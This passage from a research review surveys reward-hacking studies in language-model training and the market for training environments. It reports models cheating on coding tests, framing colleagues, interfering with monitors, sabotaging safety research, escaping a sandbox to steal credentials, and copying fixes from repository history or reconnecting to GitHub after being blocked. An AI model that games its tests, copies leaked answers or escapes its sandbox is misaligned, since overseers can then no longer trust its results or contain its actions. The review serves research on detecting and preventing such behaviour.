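1. The model learns that the loopholes exist. In one version, the instructions for each task describe them. In the other, the model trains on invented documents, such as news articles and research papers, that mention them.
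2. The model trains with reinforcement learning on coding tasks with three loopholes. Each one makes the tests report success whether or not the program solves the problem.
3. The researchers put the model through six tests of misbehaviour that have nothing to do with passing coding tests.

The first step deals with exploration, since a model that never tries a loophole never earns a reward for it.

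*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that learning to cheat drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring systems and sabotage of safety research. The invented documents alone had not raised the overall misalignment score, which suggests that the reinforcement learning caused the increase.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested remedies. Preventing the cheating worked. Further training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks, so someone who only chatted with the model could have thought it was gone. In a third remedy, inoculation prompting, researchers tell the model during training that cheating is allowed, so that rewarding a successful cheat does not also reward disobedience. Rogero reports that this worked better, but that nobody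 fully understands why, that later work found gaps in it, and that its developers recommend it only alongside other defences.

### An open version with a weaker effect

Golechha and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute trained two sizes of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS (20 and 120 billion parameters) and two sizes of Olmo 3 (7 and 32 billion), from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release of the whole development process, including training data, as well as the finished model. Golechha and colleagues could therefore add the invented documents right after pretraining, without pretraining a model themselves.

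They used competitive programming problems as tasks and added the three loopholes. They kept problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, which made cheating more consistent. This is probably because honest attempts nearly always fail on such problems, so group-based training gives a rare successful cheat a large advantage over the rest of its group.

When the instructions described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four models still learned to cheat under most training settings. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but both GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often some of the cheating models gave misaligned answers.

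| Model, and how it learned of the loopholes | Questions from the insecure-code study | Questions about alignment | Monitor Disruption | Frame Colleague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, instructions | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1.0% | 18.0% |
| Olmo 32B, instructions | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, instructions | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4.0% | 65.0% |
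| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 7.5% | 10.0% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 1.5% | 9.0% | 25.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 1.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

Most of the effect comes from Frame Colleague, a test that gives the model a chance to frame a colleague. The run that scored 65% on this test averaged 4% on the other three. Golechha and colleagues give the run an overall score of 12.8%, although its four results average 19.3%. The lower figure is the sum of the four results divided by six, so it apparently still includes two tests that the researchers had dropped, counting each as zero.

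As a control, they repeated the training with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was clearly more misaligned after learning to cheat than after the control. The result for Olmo 7B was less clear, because the control also made it slightly more misaligned. Contrary to Anthropic's finding, the documents alone raised misalignment in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, so cheating can't explain all of the misalignment in those models.

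The two teams also marked answers differently. Golechha and colleagues found that the original marking often counted gibberish, confusion or evasive answers from small models as misaligned, so they switched to a stricter marker, Claude Opus 4.6. They also dropped some tests, including one that required decoding a simple cipher, which most open models couldn't do. These differences in measurement may explain part of the gap between the two studies.

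Golechha and colleagues report one result that has no counterpart in Anthropic's paper. When training included a penalty for drifting from the starting model, some models wrote out what looked like an honest attempt and then submitted a cheat. Without the penalty, they discussed the cheat openly and showed more misalignment. This may be because changing a long piece of reasoning incurs a larger penalty than changing a few lines of code. The researchers compared only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause.

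They published the trained models, the environments, the invented documents, the prompts and the settings. The training code is still private because it depends on the institute's internal systems, but they provide instructions for repeating the work with a public library.

### Cheating that did not spread

In mid-2026, another team trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, a large Chinese open-weight model, without telling either model about any loopholes. The team's environments combined existing software-repair tasks with new ones, and were more varied than the institute's programming problems. Many of the exploits depended on the details of a task, so a model couldn't rely on memorising three tricks.

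Both models learned to cheat, and cheated more often in some environments they had never seen. GPT-OSS often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat. But both models scored close to zero on Anthropic's six tests of misbehaviour, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with monitoring, as it had before training. The team then tried to provoke wider misalignment by adding stern instructions never to cheat. The models followed the instructions for a while and their reward fell, then they went back to cheating without becoming misaligned in other ways.

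The trained models are public, but other researchers have to ask for the full environment code. The environments teach models to cheat, and the team feared that AI companies might train on any public environment without checking it. The UK institute published its three loopholes anyway. They are probably less useful for teaching a model to cheat in general, and so less useful for studying the question.

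*Investigating reward hacking* describes a more basic problem. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a testbed called djinn with about 750 coding problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed grader, and a secure grader marks the same answers. If an answer passes the flawed grader but fails the secure one, the model has probably cheated, but sometimes it has tried to solve the problem properly and made a mistake that the weaker tests missed.

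EleutherAI tried many forms of reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. The researchers then trained several models directly on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When asked to find exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. When not asked, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. A replication can therefore fail because the chosen model rarely cheats unless asked, even if it is able to, before anyone can measure wider misalignment.

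### When cheating takes over

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) studies the start of cheating at a much smaller scale. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, to write short texts under rules such as "exactly five sentences" and "no commas". The reward also included a secret bonus for using an irrelevant word, such as "silver":

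$$r = (1-w)\,r_{\text{visible}} + w\,r_{\text{hidden}}$$

Here $r_{\text{visible}}$ depends on the rules, $r_{\text{hidden}}$ on whether the word appears, and $w$ sets the weight of the bonus.

Cheating emerged even when it was very rare at first. In an experiment with stories about a forest, the word "forgotten" initially appeared in 7.8% of stories and reached half of them after 11 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and reached 48% by step 100. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would at first appear in about one batch in five, so most early updates had no example of it to reinforce.

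The difficulty of the honest task also affected how quickly the model adopted "silver". When the model had to satisfy every rule to earn any visible reward, that reward stayed near zero, and "silver" reached half of the answers in 38 steps. This took 47 steps with a single easy rule that the model already followed, and 77 with seven rules and partial credit. If every answer in a group gets the same visible reward, only the bonus separates them, so the update trains the model only to earn the bonus. A sparse reward can therefore encourage reward hacking as well as slow learning, while partial credit lets the honest task influence the update too.

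Two attempts to block the word "silver" backfired. A rule against the letter "v" made the honest reward harder to raise, and the word spread faster. An instruction not to write about metals moved the start of sustained cheating from step 64 to step 41. Such a small model may respond more to the mention of metals than to the word "not". A planted bonus is simpler than a flaw in a set of code tests, so these results may not hold for coding agents. But the environment is public, and one run took 30 minutes and cost $0.64, so other researchers can easily check these results.

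### Anthropic rolls back its training

Anthropic had similar trouble with real training runs. It published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, a month after disclosing that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It reports that in February the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and had learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training with a version of the model from before it learned these behaviors.

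By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed a warning as a false alarm and left a flawed environment in training. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks, and some were still paused at the end of August.

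To test the effects of such environments, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments that Anthropic knew to be exploitable. In simulated security tests, the model broke out of its isolated computer, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack in these simulations.

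The model seemed well behaved in tests that had no clear grader or where misbehaving would not raise the score. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, whereas in the 2025 result, cheating led to sabotage of safety research. The new model looks more like an extreme version of the cheating Kimi and GPT-OSS models, which pursued high scores without becoming generally malicious. Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed to the real break-ins but does not consider cheating in training the only cause.

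### Why the results differ

| Models trained | Environments | Misbehaviour beyond the coding tasks | Are the environments public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (2025) | Anthropic's production coding tasks | Strong, including sabotage | No |
| Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Programming contests with three loopholes | Weak and inconsistent | Yes |
| Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Varied, mostly software engineering | Almost none | On request |
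| Opus-sized Claude (2026) | 80 flawed production environments | Severe, but only where a score was at stake | No |

The models themselves may explain the difference. Golechha and colleagues suggest that open models associate cheating with immorality less strongly than Claude does, or have a weaker sense of their own identity. A model might have to conclude "I am a bad model" from its cheating before it behaves badly elsewhere. But Kimi and GPT-OSS do become misaligned when researchers train them directly on examples of bad behaviour. If Anthropic shared its environments, outsiders could train Olmo 3 on them. The environments would account for much of the gap if Olmo then became strongly misaligned; otherwise, the cause would more likely be Claude or its earlier training.

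Training on the invented documents might teach a model to associate cheating with a malicious character before it cheats. The team that trained Kimi used no such documents, which could explain its result. However, both Anthropic and the UK institute saw some misalignment when they described the loopholes only in the instructions. Researchers could settle much of this by training copies of Olmo 3 in a shared set of environments, varying only whether each copy was first trained on the documents. They couldn't do the same with Claude, because only Anthropic can retrain it.

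The evidence conflicts on whether more varied tasks lead to more misalignment. Golechha and colleagues suspect that their models memorised three tricks, and that more varied loopholes would produce more misalignment by teaching a general habit of cheating. The Kimi experiment had more variety but produced less misalignment. Its researchers considered the reverse explanation, that a few simple tricks give a model a single identity as a cheater, while many different tricks give it only a collection of techniques. The two experiments also used different models, tasks and preparation, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. Shared environments would help most here, by letting one laboratory train the same model with 3, 10 and 50 kinds of loophole and leave everything else unchanged.

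Failed attempts may also be missing from the record. Researchers discussing the later results mentioned unpublished failures to produce wider misalignment through reward hacking, some from before Anthropic's paper. Leaving these out would make the effect look more common than it is, but would not make Anthropic's own measurements wrong. Open environments can't reveal these failures, but they would make a failure easier to interpret, because a team using the same environment as everyone else could rule out a difference in environment as the cause.

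### A null result that anyone can inspect

A related finding from OpenAI and the research group Apollo Research shows how much easier it is to check a finding when the model is open. OpenAI defines reward-seeking as behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that is only trying to do the task.

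To separate the two, the researchers changed what a model believed about its grader. They trained it on invented documents that describe the grader's preferences and the conflicting preferences of someone else, such as users. For example, the documents might say that graders like short answers and users like long ones. If the model then writes shorter answers, it is following the grader's preference. The researchers did this from several points in a model's reinforcement learning to see whether the tendency changed. Rogero reports that OpenAI's o3 strongly favoured the grader's preferences, and increasingly so as training went on.

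Outsiders can't repeat this on o3 because OpenAI has not released the model's intermediate versions. Ai2 had published versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A researcher who writes as vigji tried it on that model for a course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (posted 4 December 2026), and did not find the effect.

This doesn't refute the result for o3, a different model with different training. The invented documents might also have failed to change what Olmo believed. But vigji published the code, the documents, the trained components and every test output, so others can check for this directly. The original team has also released its invented documents, according to its post *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, so others can test whether differences in wording explain the different results. Nobody outside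 OpenAI can do the equivalent check on o3.

### How often coding agents cheat

Finished coding agents are easier to study than training runs, because researchers can test them without access to the company's environments. For *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) took 89 public tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, and added to each task a folder containing the solution and the tests. A program records whether the agent opens these files, so no person or language model has to judge the agent's intentions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this approach earlier with text-based games.

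The table gives the share of tasks on which each agent opened the planted files. The general warning said only that the environment might contain a vulnerability and that the agent should avoid it.

| Model | No warning | General warning | Told of a possible leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
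| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

Roth and colleagues consider the general warning the most realistic condition, because a designer can ask an agent not to cheat but can't list loopholes that nobody has found yet. The warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. Gemini's rate rose, but only by about 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so the increase may be due to chance. Each agent attempted each task only once per condition, so small gaps between models, such as the one between Claude and GPT under the general warning, mean little.

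The figures in the first column may also overstate misconduct. A notice in the folder says that it contains reference solutions and tests, but does not forbid reading them. An agent looking around its working directory could open them without breaking any instruction. In one such run, Claude told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to start again without it. The last column is better evidence of misconduct, since those agents had a direct order. In one case, GLM had already run the forbidden files and reasoned that the order only prohibited reading them. But the method misses any cheating that doesn't involve the planted files, so the true rate of reward hacking could be higher.

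Agents cheated more on harder tasks, which fits the results from training. But under the general warning, half of the agents that opened the files did so in the first quarter of the attempt, so cheating was not just a last resort.

How often models cheat depends heavily on what kind of cheating a benchmark allows. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models, all but Gemini, on two other benchmarks. The models cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the instructions and an agent can pass only by cheating, but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. Of the four, GLM-5.2 cheated most often on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. Rogero cites a review by the software company Cursor, in which a language model classified 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successful solutions on one coding benchmark as coming from finding a known answer. Rogero also finds mixed evidence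 on whether more capable models cheat more.

Roth and colleagues published all 89 environments and 2,225 recorded attempts, so others can apply a stricter or looser definition of cheating to the same behaviour. Public tasks also let outsiders search for flaws that nobody planted. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) took 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks, made more than 40,000 attempts with prompts that encouraged cheating, and catalogued 331 exploitable tasks, or about 18%. Outsiders can't run the same search on Anthropic's environments, and Anthropic's figure of more than 10% is not comparable because it includes broken and misconfigured tasks.

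## Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 tasks: what an open release contains

Most environments that AI companies use to train language models are as private as Anthropic's. In September 2026, however, Xiaomi released a set of training tasks along with its MiMo-V2.6 models. The next month, outsiders reported a serious flaw in the coding tasks.

### What a training task costs

In early 2026, for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at companies that build environments or train models on them. An environment might be a working copy of a booking website or a spreadsheet program, which can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often has only one task, because another copy of a repository (a project's code and its saved history) is easy to set up.

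| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Supply contract | Often six or seven figures per quarter |

The website price comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, and the others come from people in the industry. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Computing power costs far more. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026.

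Two founders independently said that an exclusive deal costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one. Suppose a builder could sell a task to five companies for $1,000 each. An exclusive buyer would have to pay about $5,000 to make up for the four lost sales. If the builder published the task instead, it would probably lose all five sales.

Companies that build their own environments have different reasons for secrecy. Some build them in-house partly to keep their training priorities confidential, and competitors could learn a lot from the tasks about what the next model is supposed to do. Publishing a task can also spoil it, because its solution may end up in the text used to pretrain later models.

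### What buyers want

Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality, even though, according to Barber and Denain, models had become better at avoiding hacking over the previous year. A high reward has to mean that the model really did the task, and one founder said that ensuring this takes "many many iterations" of checking.

Buyers also care about difficulty, since a model can't learn from a task it always fails. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 92% in 128 attempts, but 28% in 16, the number Xiaomi used for each task in a training update.

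If no attempt succeeds, the task may be impossible rather than hard. A model that succeeds once in 200 attempts on average will fail all 128 attempts in a test 53% of the time, so the test alone can't show which it is. One founder would want a second person to solve such a task without seeing the answer.

Another interviewee suggested a mix of tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%. The model may become able to solve the 0% tasks after some training on the others. Once its success rate on a task reached about 70%, the developer might drop that task. A task at 70% still gives a signal, because nearly every group of 16 attempts includes both successes and failures, but the developer presumably expects to gain more by using the computing power on something harder.

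Producing many tasks of this quality is largely a management problem. One founder said that experts are fairly easy to find, but supervising them and checking their work is hard. A researcher at a newer AI company wondered how to make sure contractors weren't having language models write the tasks.

### What Xiaomi published

XiaomiMiMo's *MiMo-V2.6*, Xiaomi's official listing on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains weights for three models and no environments. Two are the main models, Pro and Flash, and the third is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that Xiaomi trained by distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a stronger one's output. TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026) says the company also released research resources for reinforcement learning. Reports of the release mention about 7,000 tasks, and 989 environments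 used with the Qwen model. At the prices Barber and Denain heard, 7,000 tasks would cost between $1.4 million and $14 million.

The release attracted attention partly because Pro performed well. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Better than DeepSeek'* that it was then the highest-ranked model with downloadable weights on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. It scored 46, compared with 53 for the best closed models.

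雷峰网's *深度拆解 MiMo-V2.6* ("Taking MiMo-V2.6 apart"), a Chinese technical analysis, describes how Xiaomi trained the Pro and Flash models. Pro has 1.02 trillion parameters and uses about 42 billion for each token, while Flash has 309 billion and uses 15 billion. Xiaomi trained each model on coding, general computer tasks, images and cybersecurity in a single run, instead of training a separate specialist for each area. It also varied the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, so that the model couldn't rely on features specific to one interface.

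Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or 25,088 attempts. Thirty updates required about 750,000 attempts per model. The attempts varied widely in duration, so Xiaomi ran acting, grading and training independently. A machine that finished a short attempt could start another without waiting for the longest one.

Published cost figures differ mainly because they come from different dates. Xiaomi showed the training live on a public web page, and *罗福莉也学雷军玩直播！小米新模型训练首次公开，一小时狂烧20万* (2026), a Chinese news report from 爱范儿, recorded the cost so far on 17 September. TechNode reports the cost of the complete runs.

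| | Pro | Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Updates completed when the report appeared | 12 | 17 |
| Cost up to then | $806,349 | $354,499 |
| Cost of all 30 updates | $2.62 million | $850,000 |

These figures imply that updates became more expensive. Pro's first 12 updates cost about $67,000 each and the remaining 18 about $101,000 each. Flash's average cost per update rose from $21,000 to $38,000. Longer attempts would explain this, although the live page may also have left out some costs that Xiaomi counted later.

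Over the whole run, an attempt by Pro cost about $3.50. Attempts in the first 12 updates averaged about 83,000 tokens. A grader that reported only success or failure would give the model a single bit of information for an attempt of that length.

Few outside laboratories could afford to repeat Pro's training, even with the tasks, so the 9-billion-parameter model is a more realistic starting point. According to *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, Xiaomi's technical report describes successful reinforcement learning on this model and tests of the model with harnesses it had not trained on.

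### Are cheap tasks a false economy?

Xiaomi's figures also help in judging the common argument that developers should buy expensive tasks because a cheap, poor one could waste the money spent on computing power to train on it. Barber and Denain infer this from Mechanize's estimate that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing power for each task in training. Mechanize builds and sells environments, so it would benefit if buyers accepted the argument.

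Suppose 40% of tasks at $200 are sound, compared with 90% of tasks at $2,000. With $2,400 of computing power per task, each sound task costs

$$\frac{200+2400}{0.4} = \$6{,}500 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{2000+2400}{0.9} \approx \$4{,}900$$

so the expensive tasks are the better buy. For Pro, however, 16 attempts at one task cost about $56. If a developer used each task seven times, the computing power would cost about $390, and a sound task would cost about $1,500 from the cheap supplier and $2,700 from the expensive one.

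The percentages are invented, and other companies' models may cost more to run, but the conclusion depends on how much computing power each task uses. The calculation also includes only the money wasted on a bad task. A task that rewards cheating can do further damage, so soundness is worth paying for even when computing power is cheap.

### Comparing successful attempts

A pass-or-fail reward gives the same score to every solution that passes the tests, even if some are better than others. 雷峰网 gives an example in which five of 16 attempts pass. One finds the cause quickly and changes only the necessary code. Another passes only after many useless searches, and a third makes many unnecessary changes.

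Xiaomi used two methods to separate them. In groupwise reward synthesis, a grader compares several attempts at the same task, writes marking criteria based on the differences, and combines the resulting quality score with the test results. In groupwise advantage redistribution, a grader ranks the successful attempts during training and moves some credit from the worse ones to the better. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the company's technical report, explains that this grader can inspect the code and run extra tests, and that it declares a tie when the differences are inconclusive.

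The second method starts from GRPO's advantage, but without dividing by the standard deviation. If four of 16 attempts succeed, each success gets 0.75, for a total of 3. The grader might redistribute that total as 1.2, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The credit still goes to whole attempts, not to the steps that made them better. *Arctic-SWE* notes that Xiaomi also applied separate penalties to faulty stretches within an attempt.

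Redistribution can't work when every attempt succeeds, because such a group has no credit to move. 雷峰网 reports that it can, but *Arctic-SWE* also states that redistribution needs both successes and failures. The marking criteria can still separate attempts when all of them pass.

For open-ended tasks without a reliable automatic grader, Xiaomi extended the teacher method from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*. The extended method cuts a teacher's recorded attempt at some point and has the student continue from there. If the important decision comes at step 40, the student can practise it without generating the first 39 steps. Go-Explore similarly started its Atari agent near the end of a successful recording.

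Another laboratory could reproduce the pass-or-fail reward from the tasks and tests alone, but it would need the same grading model and instructions to repeat the comparisons, and the teachers' recordings to repeat the last stage. If a grader runs on a company's paid service, the reward can change whenever that company updates the model.

### The answer in the repository's history

Developers often make coding tasks from real bugs. They take a project as it was just before someone fixed the bug, describe the problem, and use the project's tests to check the model's repair. But projects can be stored with Git, a program that keeps their past versions, and a careless copy includes the versions saved after the fix. A model can then find the real fix in the saved changes and copy it. The copied code is correct, so it passes the tests, and the result doesn't show whether the model wrote the fix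 itself.

This had happened before Xiaomi's release. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that users of the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified found agents searching the repository's history for information about its future state. NIST also reports that the testing company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks.

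Deleting the later versions may not be enough. Developers of Alibaba's Qwen coding models also removed the repository's links to the online original, along with other branches and version labels. Later in reinforcement learning, the agents began reconnecting the repository to GitHub, where the project was hosted, or downloading a new copy. Training had rewarded them for finding the answer, so blocking one route encouraged them to find another.

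Xiaomi knew about the danger. According to *Arctic-SWE*, the company's measures included cleaning up the environments, cutting them off from the network and auditing the attempts. Xiaomi also checked that the tests matched the written instructions, that repeated runs gave the same reward, and that graders accepted good solutions and rejected bad ones.

Even so, the model evaluation company Vals AI reported in October 2026 that in two-thirds of the coding tasks, the answer remained in the repository's history and the model found it. A hypothetical model that can honestly solve 20% of tasks but copies the answer wherever it is available would score 73%, by passing all of the two-thirds with available answers and a fifth of the rest.

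The finding doesn't show how much MiMo-V2.6 learned to copy. When Xiaomi's grader confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked or outside answer, it changed the reward to zero before the advantages were calculated. Suppose five of 16 attempts pass and one of the five copied. Without the correction, all five get an advantage of +0.69. With it, the copied attempt gets −0.25 and the other four get +0.75 each.

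However, the correction fails if all five successful attempts copied, because the whole group then scores zero and the update does nothing to discourage copying. This would happen most often on tasks that the model can hardly ever solve honestly, which are also the tasks where looking for the answer would help it most. The correction also depends on the grader detecting the copying.

Other laboratories face a greater risk because, in this part of its training, Xiaomi relied on the grader, not the tasks, to guard against copied answers. Anyone who downloads the leaky tasks and rewards a model only for passing the tests will reward every copied answer in full.

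Because the tasks were public, Vals AI could examine them without Xiaomi's cooperation and discover that many were unsound. A laboratory could also remove the later history from the tasks, train the 9-billion-parameter model on the original and cleaned versions, and measure how much of the improvement remains.

### Thousands of environments, but how many good ones?

Environments are no longer scarce in number, since public hubs list thousands of them. These hubs include Prime Intellect's Environments Hub, Hugging Face, and OpenEnv, an open framework that uses Gym's `reset` and `step` commands. *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report*, by Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, describes Prime Intellect's release of a model with 106 billion parameters, along with the training software, the complete recipe and a large collection of environments from the Environments Hub.

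Companies can also produce coding tasks automatically. MiniMax's *post training experience and insights for agent models* describes a system that turns public code from GitHub into tasks with tests. The system had produced more than 140,000 tasks from over 10,000 code changes, or roughly 14 for each change, so the number of tasks overstates their variety.

Quality is harder to measure than quantity. A researcher at an AI lab told Barber and Denain that many builders have a language model quickly produce a buggy copy of a website, and that this had led to "a large amount of useless bad environments". This is one person's opinion, and it was about copied websites in particular.

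In an OpenEnv task to draw a bird, a small model raised its score without drawing one. The environment ran properly but trained the wrong behavior. A researcher who has the pictures and an open grader can see the failure and look for what the grader was rewarding.

Flawed tasks are also difficult to repair in bulk. An audit of SWE-bench Verified found that, across results from 134 models, success rates averaged 14 percentage points higher on tasks with exploitable tests than on more robust tasks that people had rated equally difficult. Some of that difference may come from honest mistakes that the weak tests missed. The auditors then had a language model write better tests for 11 broken tasks. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the known correct solution. Adding the new tests without checking them would have made the reward sometimes impossible to earn.

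Many of the people who describe the market have a stake in it. Companies such as Mechanize can charge more if buyers believe good environments are rare. Prime Intellect sells computing power and training services, so it benefits when free environments are plentiful and more people train models on them. Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees also buy or sell environments, or work for companies that do. Their agreement on prices is useful evidence, but their view of what the market needs is less independent.

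The two sides also measure different things. A leading AI company needs a constant supply of new tasks, because its models soon learn the old ones, and it wants tasks that its competitors don't have, which no public hub can provide. A university group comparing two training methods needs a fixed set of tasks that other groups can use too. It can work with a small model, for which many tasks that Pro has mastered are still difficult. A thousand carefully checked tasks would be plenty for that group, and cleaning up Xiaomi's may be more useful to it than adding thousands of new ones to a hub.
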